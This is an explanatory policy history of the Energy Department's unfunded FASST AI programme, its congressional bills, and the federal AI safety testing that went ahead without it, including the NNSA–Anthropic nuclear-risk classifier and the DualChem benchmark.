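Kaushik, who was as worried about China as anyone at the hearing, said that counts of papers measure basic research, and that American companies were "undisputedly in the lead" on the capabilities of frontier models. Stevens had also described the United States as the clear leader in commercial AI. But Kaushik added that DeepSeek's published results were already very competitive.

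Even a close race would not by itself show that the department should take part. In *government's role in ai*, a set of working notes, Lockwood wrote that American advances in AI had come "despite, not because of, government investment". Fu and Turk disagreed, saying that the exascale project had helped to develop critical components of the chips behind today's AI models. Lockwood's counterexample was Summit, a 2018 supercomputer at Oak Ridge. Its Nvidia chips introduced circuits that are now essential for AI, but the launch announcement did not mention them, so he concluded that the department had not driven their invention. That omission is weak evidence for his conclusion, though the officials' statements do not show how much of the chips' progress depended on federal money either.

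Competition is a good reason to test foreign models quickly, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's, but it is also a constant excuse for skipping tests of American models. An official who believes that delay is the greatest danger will find it hard to hold back an American model because of an uncertain test result. Turk wanted both speed and protection against misuse and unintended behaviour, but he did not say which should take priority when they conflict.

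### Was safety a selling point?

A more cynical explanation is that the laboratories wanted new supercomputers and cited safety because it helped justify them. Lockwood (2024) came closest to making this argument in *ISC'24 recap*, written after a supercomputing conference in Hamburg that May. Stevens had argued there that science needs its own trillion-parameter models, but Lockwood could not see what such a model would do that GPT-4 or Claude could not. He wrote that the talks made a lot more sense if one "cynically" assumed that the real goal was to justify buying huge computer systems. He was writing about scientific models, so applying his suspicion to the safety language would need separate evidence.

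Some evidence suggests that the proposal was motivated by more than safety. The exascale project was ending and its staff needed new work. The industry letter of support that Manchin entered in the hearing record came from AMD, Arm, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and Micron, all of which make or design computing hardware. In October 2023, Stevens and colleagues listed their ten risks in the main part of their presentation, under a heading that called responsible AI research necessary for the department's missions. When Stevens presented to a computing advisory committee in May 2024, the same list was in the backup slides. Manchin told the hearing that his bill would "verify the safety of new large language models", but its text did not require anyone to verify any particular model.

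But the NNSA's work is evidence that safety was more than a selling point for FASST. NNSA staff were studying nuclear risks from AI before the executive order required it, and without any money from FASST. In September 2023, when FASST was still only a loose proposal, Turk described efforts with companies to analyse models' answers and develop safeguards.

Both motives were probably present, in different parts of the department. Weapons specialists had a real problem to study, and supporters of a large computing programme could cite it in support. The motives matter less than whether the research and the computing programme had to go together, and Lockwood thought they did not. He believed it was too late for the government to play a significant role in leading AI, but he listed trustworthiness, safety and security among the areas where it has a "unique interest". In a separate note on FASST,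 he wrote that of the benefits the department had advertised, which ranged from scientific discovery to clean energy, AI governance seemed "most compelling".

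## How much money was proposed, and why did Congress not provide it?

Manchin and Murkowski first proposed giving FASST $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in all. This was an authorisation, so Congress would still have had to provide the money separately. By November 2024 the senators had taken the figure out of their bill. The Congress ended six weeks later without either chamber voting on the bill.

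### The $12 billion in the July bill

The best-known funding figure for FASST came from the two senators, not the department. One year at that level would have exceeded the $1.8 billion cost of the department's entire Exascale Computing Project.

The money was for section 4 of the U.S. Senate bill, which contained the four components as well as the AI centres, the AI risk programme and shared resources such as datasets and automated laboratories. It did not cover the later sections on energy permits, grid connections and data centres' electricity use.

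The senators reserved money for two purposes:

- **Centres.** Each of at least eight centres would receive at least $30 million a year, and 8 × $30 million = $240 million.
- **Training.** At least 10% of the money would go to educating and training AI workers, and 10% of $2.4 billion is also $240 million.

Together these minimums come to $480 million a year, a fifth of the total. The Secretary of Energy could have decided how to divide the other $1.92 billion a year, or $9.6 billion over five years. This remainder might have been somewhat larger, because spending by a centre that trained students could perhaps have counted towards both minimums.

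Congress often appropriates less than it has authorised. In that case, the money for training would have shrunk in proportion, but the centres' minimum was a fixed sum. If Congress had provided $500 million a year, 79% less than authorised, the eight centres would have taken $240 million and training $50 million. That would have left $210 million for everything else, 89% less than under full funding. At about $267 million a year, nothing would have remained. The AI risk programme had no minimum of its own, so a small appropriation would have threatened it more than the centres.

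The authorisation also lasted only five years, although a centre could receive support for up to seven, with a possible five-year renewal.

### No safety budget

The senators set aside no money specifically for the safety component or the AI risk programme, so any figure for FASST's "safety budget" is an estimate that depends heavily on the method used.

Dividing the unreserved $1.92 billion equally among the four components gives the safety component $480 million a year, but nothing in the bill suggests equal shares, and supercomputers cost far more than most research. The safety component also included building "best-in-class" foundation models, which could have used most of its money. The AI risk programme was not one of the four components, so this method gives it nothing.

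Another method starts from the staff that testing would need. With 60 specialists at $400,000 a year each, including equipment and overheads (both numbers are invented), the AI risk programme would have cost $24 million a year, or 1% of the authorisation. The two estimates differ by a factor of 20, and the bill allowed either. Congress would have learned the real figure only afterwards, from the Secretary's annual report on each programme's spending.

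### How the money left the Senate bill

The text that Manchin reported from committee on 21 November 2024 dropped the $2.4 billion authorisation, the minimum funding for the centres and the share reserved for training. It kept most of the duties the money was meant to pay for. The Secretary would still have had to set up at least eight centres and hire and train at least 500 new researchers. At an assumed $250,000 a year each, the researchers alone would have cost $125 million a year.

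Congress could still legally fund FASST after the sum was removed, because a law that creates a programme normally gives Congress enough authority to pay for it, even if the law names no amount. The department also already had an AI research programme under the 2021 defence authorisation act. But FASST's supporters had lost a funding target to hold Congress to. The change would have given the Secretary some freedom to spend more or less on safety.

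The sponsors removed the money themselves. It was already missing from section 4 of the replacement text that Manchin drafted for himself and Murkowski, so opponents did not force it out by amendment at the committee's meeting. The sponsors may still have been trying to satisfy colleagues. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate without the written report that usually explains such changes.

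#### Was it the national debt?

Manchin's opening remarks on 19 November offer the best clue to why Congress did not provide the money (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *Energy and Natural Resources Committee Clears Record Amount of Pending Legislation*, 2024). He said he was "particularly proud" of the AI bill, then warned that several bills before the committee would "carry a score", meaning they would cost the government money. The national debt had passed $35 trillion that summer, and he would not let those bills go further until someone found a way to pay for them.

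Perhaps he and Murkowski dropped the $2.4 billion so that his own objection would not apply to their bill. Two smaller changes in the November text also suggest they were thinking about cost. They told the Secretary to consider using existing public and private resources, and they added reducing cost to the aims of the shared resources.

However, Manchin did not include the AI bill among those that would carry a score, and the objection may never have applied to it. Budget officials distinguish direct spending, which follows automatically from a law, from spending that depends on a later appropriation. For example, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2024) estimated that a bill on extreme heat would not affect direct spending but would cost $22 million over five years if Congress appropriated the authorised amounts. FASST's $2.4 billion also depended on later appropriations, so if Manchin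 was worried only about direct spending, he had no reason to remove the bill.

The committee may also have treated another expensive bill differently. Washington Technology's *Bipartisan quantum funding bill advances from committee* (2024) valued a quantum computing bill approved at the same meeting at $2.5 billion over five years. If that figure is right, the committee had no general rule against large authorisations. But the figure may come from an earlier version of the bill, since the U.S. Congress's *Department of Energy Quantum Leadership Act of 2024* (2024) shows that the committee replaced the whole text of that bill too.

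Manchin and Murkowski could also have left the sum blank to make it easier to negotiate with the House, where the proposed figure was much lower. Nobody involved has given that reason on the record. The debt explanation is plausible and has some support, but it is still a guess.

#### Money for screening visitors

The November text does authorise money for one purpose, the new review of foreign visitors to the laboratories. The committee allowed "such sums as may be necessary" for each fiscal year from 2024 to 2032. (The government's fiscal year starts on 1 October of the previous calendar year.)

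The clause giving visitor screening open-ended funding was probably borrowed from another bill, so it is weak evidence that the senators cared more about visitors than about AI safety, which had no funding. Fiscal 2024 had ended seven weeks before the committee met, so the clause was probably written earlier. At the September hearing, Manchin had said that he and Barrasso had spent several months working on laboratory security with members of the Intelligence Committee, and that he expected to finish the work in that year's defence authorisation act. CBO also describes a review of visitors in S. 3162, a separate bill on testing AI systems for vulnerabilities.

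### The House bill's smaller sum

Williams proposed $300 million for each fiscal year from 2025 through 2030 in the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a total of $1.8 billion. The annual amount was one-eighth of what the senators had proposed in July.

Axios (2024) reported that Williams's House bill would authorise FASST, but the bill's text never uses that name. The description was fair in substance, because the bill covered much of the same ground, including datasets, computing and AI risk, and the department could have chosen the programme's name.

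The House Science Committee changed the bill before approving it, in part through Williams's own "manager's amendment", a package of revisions from the member in charge of a bill. The committee's published summary doesn't detail its contents, so the $300 million is certain only for the bill as Williams introduced it.

| | Senate bill, July 2024 | Senate bill, November 2024 | House bill as introduced |
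|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly authorisation | $2.4 billion | No stated sum | $300 million |
| Period | Five years from enactment | None stated | Fiscal 2025 to 2030 |
| Total | $12 billion | No stated sum | $1.8 billion |
| Research centres | At least 8, with at least $30 million a year each | At least 8, with no minimum sum | At least 2 institutes, with no minimum sum |
| Share for training | At least 10% | None | None |
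| New researchers | At least 500 | At least 500 | Optional, with no number |
| Reserved for AI safety | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Foreign-visitor review | Not included | Whatever is necessary, fiscal 2024 to 2032 | Not included |

### What was the department already spending?

The department had an AI budget before FASST. The Energy Sciences Coalition's *Department of Energy Quantum and Artificial Intelligence Legislation Support Letter* (2024) put the department's planned AI investment for fiscal 2025 at $455 million. The coalition represents more than 100 universities, scientific societies and companies, many of which stood to gain from a larger programme.

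The $455 million was separate from FASST. The Biden administration had requested it in the 2025 budget it sent to Congress in March 2024, two months before Turk announced FASST. It is unclear whether FASST funding would have been added to this sum or would have covered some of the same work. If FASST had been wholly additional, the July bill would have raised the department's AI spending to as much as $2.855 billion a year. If FASST had absorbed all the existing work, the new money would have been at most $1.945 billion. The House bill's $300 million was less than the department already planned to spend, so Congress could have provided all of it without increasing AI spending.

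The coalition asked for at least $1 billion a year, to build on the $455 million. It also supported the AI risk programme, particularly for the department's nuclear work and for protecting energy infrastructure. It wanted at least 10% of the money to go to training, which it put at about $240 million. That is 10% of $2.4 billion, not $1 billion, so the coalition seems to have kept the training figure from the July bill while asking for a much smaller minimum overall. It wrote on 18 November, the day before the committee approved a text that specified no sum.

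#### The 2025 appropriations

The department's 2025 funding bill faced difficulty in the House from the summer of 2024. On 9 July, the House Appropriations Committee voted 30 to 26 to approve a $59.2 billion bill for the department and two federal water agencies, according to *House Republicans advance cuts to clean energy programs* (Portuondo, 2024). Manchin and Murkowski introduced their bill the next day. Two weeks after the committee vote, the House cancelled its vote on the funding bill. The narrow Republican majority could not find enough votes in its own party, according to *House abandons planned vote on DOE's 2025 budget bill* (Weapons Complex Monitor, 2024).

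In their own version of the spending bill, senators directed the department to start a programme linking a quantum computer to a conventional supercomputer (Computing Research Association, 2024). Appropriators can therefore start a computing programme without a separate bill like FASST's, if their spending bill becomes law.

Congress never finished a regular 2025 funding bill for the department. Instead, it extended the previous year's funding through temporary laws, the last of which passed in March 2025 and covered the rest of the fiscal year. Such laws normally forbid agencies to start new programmes. The department pays for AI research out of many accounts, so the totals in these laws do not show how much of the planned $455 million it spent on AI.

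### Two committee votes and no floor vote

The Senate bill moved slowly. Manchin and Murkowski introduced it on 10 July 2024, and no other senator co-sponsored it. The committee held its hearing two months later and did not vote until after the November election.

The House bill started later but moved faster. Williams introduced it on 18 September, and the House Science Committee approved it a week later by voice vote, which does not record how each member voted. Picon and Norman (2024) wrote in *House DOE, nuclear, pipeline bills clear committee* that the committee's nuclear and AI bills "breezed through". Two amendments from Democrats concerned electricity. Representative Haley Stevens wanted the department to consult state and local governments for its report on data centres and energy security, and Representative Summer Lee wanted it to study how new data centres would affect the public's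 power supply.

Congress then left Washington for the election campaign. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that supported the House bill, had urged members in the last week before the break to finish work on the legislation by the end of the year.

In the election of 5 November, the Republicans won the presidency and control of the Senate. The outgoing Congress then returned for its final weeks. On 19 November, at the last business meeting Manchin chaired, the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources approved the AI bill and 74 other pieces of legislation, a record for the committee. Two days later the AI bill became number 631 on the Senate's calendar, the list of bills ready for debate. Bills on the calendar are not guaranteed a vote, and the Senate took no further action on this one. The House took no action on Williams's bill after the committee vote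 in September.

Both bills lapsed when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025. Bills do not carry over to the next Congress, so supporters would have had to introduce new ones. FASST had also lost its main sponsors in both chambers, because Manchin had retired from the Senate and Williams had lost his seat in the election.

### Why the bills failed

Neither bill reached a floor vote. The Senate bill was placed on the calendar only 43 days before the Congress ended. In that time, both chambers would have had to pass it and settle their differences over money, research centres and the AI risk programme. Congress can do this quickly when its leaders want to, often by adding a smaller bill to a large one that has to pass. Lack of time therefore explains how FASST failed better than it explains why nobody gave it priority.

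Several deeper explanations are possible:

- **Cost.** Manchin worried publicly about the debt, and the sponsors removed their $12 billion. But by December the bill named no sum for FASST, so its price should have been less of an obstacle than in July.
- **The election.** Republicans had a reason to wait for President Trump, who had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. The senators cited that order in the bill's findings. On the other hand, Murkowski is a Republican, and so is Williams, whose bill had passed easily through a committee with a Republican majority.
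- **Duplication.** Some senators worried about agencies repeating each other's work, but Manchin used this as an argument for the bill.
- **Opposition to the safety provisions.** There is little sign of this. The sponsors expanded the list of AI risks in November instead of cutting it. Members could have objected in private, though, and a voice vote does not show who was against a bill.

The election is probably the most important of these, because it gave the incoming majority a reason to put off any large new programme that a Democratic administration had designed. This is an inference from the timing, and no member of Congress is known to have given it as the reason.

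Even a bill enacted in December 2024 would not have brought quick money, because Congress was merely extending the previous year's funding.

### The end of the FASST name

Officials continued to seek public comment on FASST while the bills were failing in Congress. On 9 December 2024, Fu signed a notice reopening the comment period, citing public interest and several requests for more time. The Department of Energy published it four days later. The notice still describes FASST as "proposed", so the reopening is not evidence that the programme had started. The new deadline was 17 February 2025, four weeks after Trump's inauguration, so a different administration would decide whether to use the comments.

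Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. This removed the mandate that Stevens had seen in the order for FASST, which also had no bill before Congress.

It is unclear whether the department ever formally cancelled FASST. It had little need to, because FASST had no law or budget behind it and could end when officials stopped using the name.

The later history of Fu's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies is also unclear. Manchin and Murkowski had tried to make the office permanent in section 8 of the Senate bill. Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary would have had to give Congress a five-year projection of the department's spending on each critical technology, including testbeds, which would have provided an official figure for planned AI spending. Without the bill, no law specifically protected the office, so a new Secretary could rename,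 merge or close it without asking Congress.

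## Which safety testing went ahead without FASST?

NNSA staff were testing companies' AI models before Turk announced FASST, and they carried on after the bills to authorise it had lapsed. They needed no new law to do so. Biden had ordered some of the work, the Commerce Department had agreed to share it, and companies had volunteered their models. But a president could withdraw the orders, and a department or company could stop taking part.

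| Activity | Began | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation tools and testbeds under Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Duty ended in January 2025; most results cannot be traced publicly |
| NNSA red-teaming of companies' models | By September 2023 | Continued until at least August 2025; later work cannot be traced |
| Agreement with the Commerce Department | August 2024 | Due to run until August 2029 |
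| Nuclear testing duties in Biden's memorandum | October 2024 | Ended in June 2026 |
| TRAINS Taskforce | November 2024 | Continued and grew |
| Nuclear-risk classifier built with Anthropic | Announced August 2025 | In use when announced; later use cannot be traced |
| AISI | 2023 | Continued as CAISI from June 2025, then as CAISSI by October 2026 |

### The executive order's testing duties

Section 4.1(b) of President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to draw up a plan for AI evaluation tools and testbeds. The Secretary then had to carry out the plan as far as existing appropriations allowed. At a minimum, the tools had to assess whether a model could produce output that posed a nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure or energy-security threat. They also had to cover "near-term extrapolations" of AI capabilities,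 or what models could not yet do but might soon. The order also called for the department to develop "guardrails" to reduce these risks.

Manchin and Murkowski put nearly the same list of threats into their bill's taxonomy. Their AI risk programme would therefore have turned part of an existing order into law, and a later president could not have revoked it alone.

Some work was under way within weeks of the order. Fu told the House committee in December 2023 that the department was conducting red-teaming tests and helping Commerce write benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. She said it would later help identify the technical conditions under which companies would have to report models and computing clusters to the government. The laboratories and their partners had set up a testbed with real electrical hardware and a software environment for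 red-teaming, to develop AI tools that detect cyberattacks on local power networks. Fu presented these as existing projects, so they show that the department had infrastructure testbeds but not that the order produced them.

The easiest results to trace came from Commerce. On 26 July 2024, the day the Energy Department's plan was due, NIST released a draft guide to managing the misuse of powerful models and Dioptra, free software that helps developers measure how much certain attacks degrade an AI system's performance. Dioptra partly met a separate duty in the order, shared by NIST and the Energy Department, to make testing environments available. Two months before these releases, NIST had launched ARIA, a programme for testing AI in conditions closer to everyday use. None of these products tests whether a model can explain how to build a nuclear weapon.

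It is much harder to tell what the Energy Department itself finished under section 4.1(b). By August 2024 it could offer Commerce time on its supercomputers and classified cloud testbeds, so at least part of the infrastructure existed. Its nuclear tests led to a safeguard in 2025, but no comparable public result exists for energy security or critical infrastructure. Secrecy may explain some of this, but the department could have named the kinds of tools it had completed without publishing test questions.

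Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which removed the duty to build these tools but did not forbid the department to use or improve them.

### The agreement with Commerce

The Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) with NIST divides AI safety testing between the Energy and Commerce departments. The Energy Department leads all classified and unclassified evaluations for nuclear and radiological threats. Commerce leads unclassified evaluations for other dangers, including chemical, biological and cyber threats, autonomy, and loss of control. The Energy Department also tests for chemical and biological threats, before and after a model's release. It can share classified findings with Commerce staff who hold clearances and have a need to know.

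Commerce negotiates with companies for access to models on behalf of both departments, so a company should not receive two competing requests. The agreement largely settled which department should lead, a question that the Senate bill's sponsors had left open. The departments' work still overlaps somewhat, because both can run unclassified chemical and biological tests. The division of work mentions neither critical infrastructure nor energy security, although both were in Biden's order. Executive Gov reports that the departments planned to study risks to energy security, but the agreement does not make anyone responsible for them.

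The last signature on the memorandum is dated 22 August 2024, three weeks before Fu told senators that the department and NIST were preparing an agreement. She may have meant that they were preparing the announcement, which came on 30 October in the Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024).

Officials based the agreement on the departments' general legal powers, so it did not lapse when Trump revoked the executive order. Its five-year term ends in August 2029. It creates no binding obligations, and either side can leave with 30 days' notice. There is no public sign that either has left, but this is weak evidence that they still work together under it.

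In August 2026 NIST announced another agreement, with the Energy Department's Office of Science, to support the Genesis Mission, the department's current AI-for-science programme. The agreement covers subjects such as biotechnology, quantum science and materials. The announcement includes projects on manufacturing and on defending infrastructure against cyberattacks, but no tests of AI models for dangerous abilities. The NNSA is not a party either, so the new agreement does not appear to replace the 2024 one.

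### The TRAINS Taskforce

On 20 November 2024 AISI set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, bringing together government specialists to test advanced models. AISI chaired the taskforce, whose first members came from the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health. The Department of Energy named ten participating national laboratories: Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River.

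The members agreed to work together to develop evaluation methods, assess risks and run red-teaming exercises. This could combine AISI's experience with general-purpose models and the laboratories' knowledge of weapons.

The taskforce continued after the change of president. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, updated in May 2026, participants now come from more than ten agencies, but it is unclear from the update whether all ten laboratories still take part. Membership is also a poor measure of activity, and no published evaluation is known to be the taskforce's own work.

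### From AISI to CAISSI

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned AISI into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST. NIST (2025) described the centre as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI, which had also been AISI's role. Lutnick gave a more political explanation, complaining in remarks quoted by CDO Magazine that national security had long served as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

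By October 2026 the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The federal government had by then adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI, which some experts called more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). NIST's AI Safety Consortium, a related group of outside organisations, also dropped "safety" from its name and became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium, with a new emphasis on innovation and adoption (The National, 2026).

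The renamed centre's stated duties are narrower. It concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The list no longer includes autonomy and loss of control, which Commerce had agreed to cover in 2024, although the words "such as" mean the centre could still cover them. The centre must still coordinate with the Energy Department on evaluations.

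#### New access to models

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let its testers examine their models before release. The companies may provide versions with some or all safeguards removed. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated AISI's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

Under the agreements, evaluators from across the government may take part in testing through TRAINS, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. A laboratory specialist could therefore help test a company's model without a separate contract between the laboratory and the company. The agreements are voluntary, however, and it is not public how often laboratory staff have used this route.

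#### Published results

The centre has continued to publish evaluations of Chinese models. NIST lists a test of DeepSeek V4 Pro from April 2026, and the centre later assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released that June. The centre has also drafted a guide to measuring uplift and is taking public comments on it until 22 February 2027.

The DualChem benchmark is closer to what the Senate's AI risk programme might have produced. The company Scale AI developed it with the centre and released it in October 2026. It has 600 questions about chemistry that has both legitimate and harmful uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale tested about 30 leading models on it. The models typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. Models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use and answered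 it anyway.

Many people who ask such questions have good reasons, so answering is not always a mistake. It is more worrying that the models' willingness to answer did not depend on the balance of risk and benefit. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low. Unlike a controlled trial, the scores don't measure uplift directly.

Government officials chose chemistry as the subject. The national laboratories' role, if any, in this or the centre's other published tests is hard to trace.

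### Are the memorandum's nuclear duties still in force?

Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024 told the Energy Department's NNSA to develop rapid classified and unclassified tests for nuclear and radiological risks, though the wording was fairly soft. The memorandum required the National Security Agency to "develop" a capability to test for cyber risks, but the Energy Department only had to "seek to develop" one for nuclear risks.

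Every deadline for the nuclear work fell after Biden left office. The department had until 21 February 2025 to seek the testing capability and until 22 April to use it for its initial evaluations. Its first yearly report to the President was due by 21 July.

Trump did not rescind the memorandum when he revoked the executive order, so it formally remained in force for more than 16 months, even though he had rejected much of the policy behind it. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, writes that Trump told officials in January 2025 to end Biden's measures to regulate advanced models. Officials could have kept the nuclear tests, because companies took part voluntarily, not under regulation. Whether the department met the deadlines is not public, nor are any reports it sent to the President.

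In June 2026 Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum and replaced it with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). The public text does not require testing models for nuclear or radiological risks. It focuses on making the AI that the government uses reliable, robust and controllable, but a model with those qualities can still help someone design a weapon.

He gave the Energy Department and several security agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with willing AI companies. The partnerships may include joint red-teaming, but their stated purpose is to protect American AI technology, for instance from rivals who copy a model by training on its answers. He also asked for a plan that should include an "AI test range" for national security, if Congress provides the money. Intelligence and defence officials, not the Energy Department, got the task of writing standard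 test methods.

A classified annex was due within 90 days. It could contain nuclear testing duties, so their absence from the public text does not prove that Trump dropped them.

Trump had signed a separate executive order on AI security a few days earlier. It set up voluntary, classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be covered, and participating developers are asked to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the agency both writes the standard and applies it, with no outside check on either. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that officials had finished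 the testing framework in August but not published it.

By 2026 the government was again interested in testing private models, but its newest programme was about hacking, and the Energy Department did not lead it.

### The nuclear classifier

The best-documented result of the NNSA's testing is a safeguard for Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The NNSA and Anthropic began working together in April 2024, a month before Turk announced FASST. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of indicators that help distinguish conversations about developing nuclear weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic could use the list because the NNSA had written it at a classification level that allowed sharing.

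Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories, much as a spam filter sorts email. They tested it in a repeating cycle:

1. Starting from NNSA examples, they generated hundreds of synthetic prompts (made-up messages to Claude), some concerning and some harmless.
2. They ran the prompts through the classifier.
3. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels.
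4. Anthropic's staff refined the classifier and began again.

The classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported the results on 21 August 2025, seven months after Trump revoked the executive order. The classifier is still a clear example of the "guardrails" that Biden had asked the department to develop.

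#### What the percentages imply

The published figures also reveal roughly how the test was made up. Since there were no false alarms, every error was a concerning prompt that the classifier missed. It missed 5.2% of the concerning prompts, and these misses made up 3.8% of all prompts. The share of prompts that were concerning was therefore about

0.038 / 0.052 = 0.73, or 73%.

An Anthropic spokesperson said there were more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. If there were exactly 300, about 220 would have been concerning and 80 harmless, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the concerning ones.

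Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are very rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of such prompts would still have about a one-in-20 chance of flagging none of the 80 (0.963⁸⁰ ≈ 0.05). The true false-alarm rate could therefore be zero, 1% or 2%.

Even a low false-positive rate matters when real threats are rare. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects, ten are concerning. A classifier that catches 95% of the concerning ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would find nine or ten of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so more than 99% of its flags would be wrong. A test in which three-quarters of the prompts are concerning cannot reveal this problem.

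#### What synthetic prompts can show

The NNSA could not show Anthropic its secrets, and Anthropic did not want to give the government its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on synthetic prompts. These let them check whether the classifier agreed with nuclear specialists on clear cases and compare successive versions of it.

The test is weaker evidence about conversations unlike its prompts. The classifier and the test both relied on the NNSA's knowledge of what to look for, so both could miss a warning sign that its specialists overlooked. Repeated refinement against the same prompts can also inflate a score, and Anthropic did not say whether the final figures came from fresh prompts.

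Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of real conversations with Claude, and it wrongly flagged some that were only about events in the Middle East. Another tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as discussions of the news. Anthropic concluded that real conversations are often more ambiguous than synthetic ones and that it needed to combine several safeguards. It did not publish a false-alarm rate for real use.

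Anthropic also reported that some of its own red-teamers sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts without knowing that the classifier was running, and the classifier flagged them. This is better evidence than the synthetic test, since nobody wrote the prompts to suit the classifier. But the red-teamers were professionals imitating an attacker, and Anthropic did not say how many attempts they made or how many the classifier missed.

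The classifier monitors conversations, so these figures don't measure how much Claude knows about nuclear weapons. The year of red-teaming examined the model itself, but Anthropic's announcement contains no findings from that work.

#### After August 2025

Anthropic said it was continuing to work with the NNSA and would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could copy it. It is not possible to tell from public sources which developers did so.

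In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk". As Klare notes, this essentially barred it from federal contracts, although many agencies still used Claude. Trump's June memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but it allows temporary exceptions for "test and evaluation arrangements". The NNSA's work with Anthropic could therefore have continued, though there is no public confirmation that it did.

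### Who pays?

The agencies mostly paid for the testing themselves, from budgets that Congress approved for broader purposes. In their 2024 agreement, the energy and commerce departments each agreed to cover their own costs and promised each other no money or staff. Members of TRAINS also contribute their own specialists and equipment. Scale developed DualChem under a cooperative research agreement, which lets a federal laboratory provide staff and facilities but not pay its private partner. Anthropic has not said what the classifier cost or who paid for it.

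The Energy Department's testing of AI models for dangerous abilities never depended on money from FASST, so the work was protected when FASST failed. However, officials could cut the testing without a vote in Congress, and outsiders might not notice because there is no public figure for what the department spends on it.

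## Which parts came back in later programmes and bills?

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, revived FASST's plans for data, computers and scientific models. It also revived some research on the reliability of models, but not the AI risk programme. Two senators had already proposed a different bill, under which the Energy Department would test commercial AI and developers who refused to take part would pay heavy fines. The main bills in Congress by the end of 2026 would have put the Commerce Department in charge of regulating AI.

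### A programme created by executive order

In the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), Trump compares the new effort to the Manhattan Project, as Stevens did with his own proposal in 2023. Trump told the Secretary of Energy to build a single platform that joins the department's supercomputers, datasets, AI models and automated laboratories. Researchers would use it to train scientific foundation models and create AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own.

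Trump signed the order on 24 November 2025. It let the department start without a new law, though several of its duties depended on appropriations. The Secretary had 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to "seek to demonstrate" a first version of the platform on at least one scientific problem.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) names Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, as the mission's leader. The mission's goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The word "safety" appears once in the announcement, in a sentence about the nuclear stockpile. Trump's order contains neither "safety" nor "trustworthy", both of which were in the title of FASST's third pillar.

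### Data, computing, models and applications

The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026) describes Genesis as organised around infrastructure, data, models and partnerships. The first three match FASST pillars. The fourth FASST pillar, applications, reappears as a list of 26 "science and technology challenges".

The data work has changed least. It belongs to the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon), a group of laboratory teams that develops data tools and AI models for Genesis. By April 2026, according to ModCon (2026), researchers could search eight catalogues holding petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Stevens had wanted 1,000 trillion tokens for FASST, but ModCon counts catalogues and datasets, not tokens, so its progress towards his target is hard to judge.

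FASST's new supercomputers also have counterparts, but companies play a larger part in them. The department is working with AMD on a supercomputer called Lux, and with Oracle and Nvidia on Equinox and Solstice. A network called the American Science Cloud connects the laboratories' computing centres with commercial cloud services. Lockwood advised relying more on industry, and this approach is closer to that advice than to the original plan.

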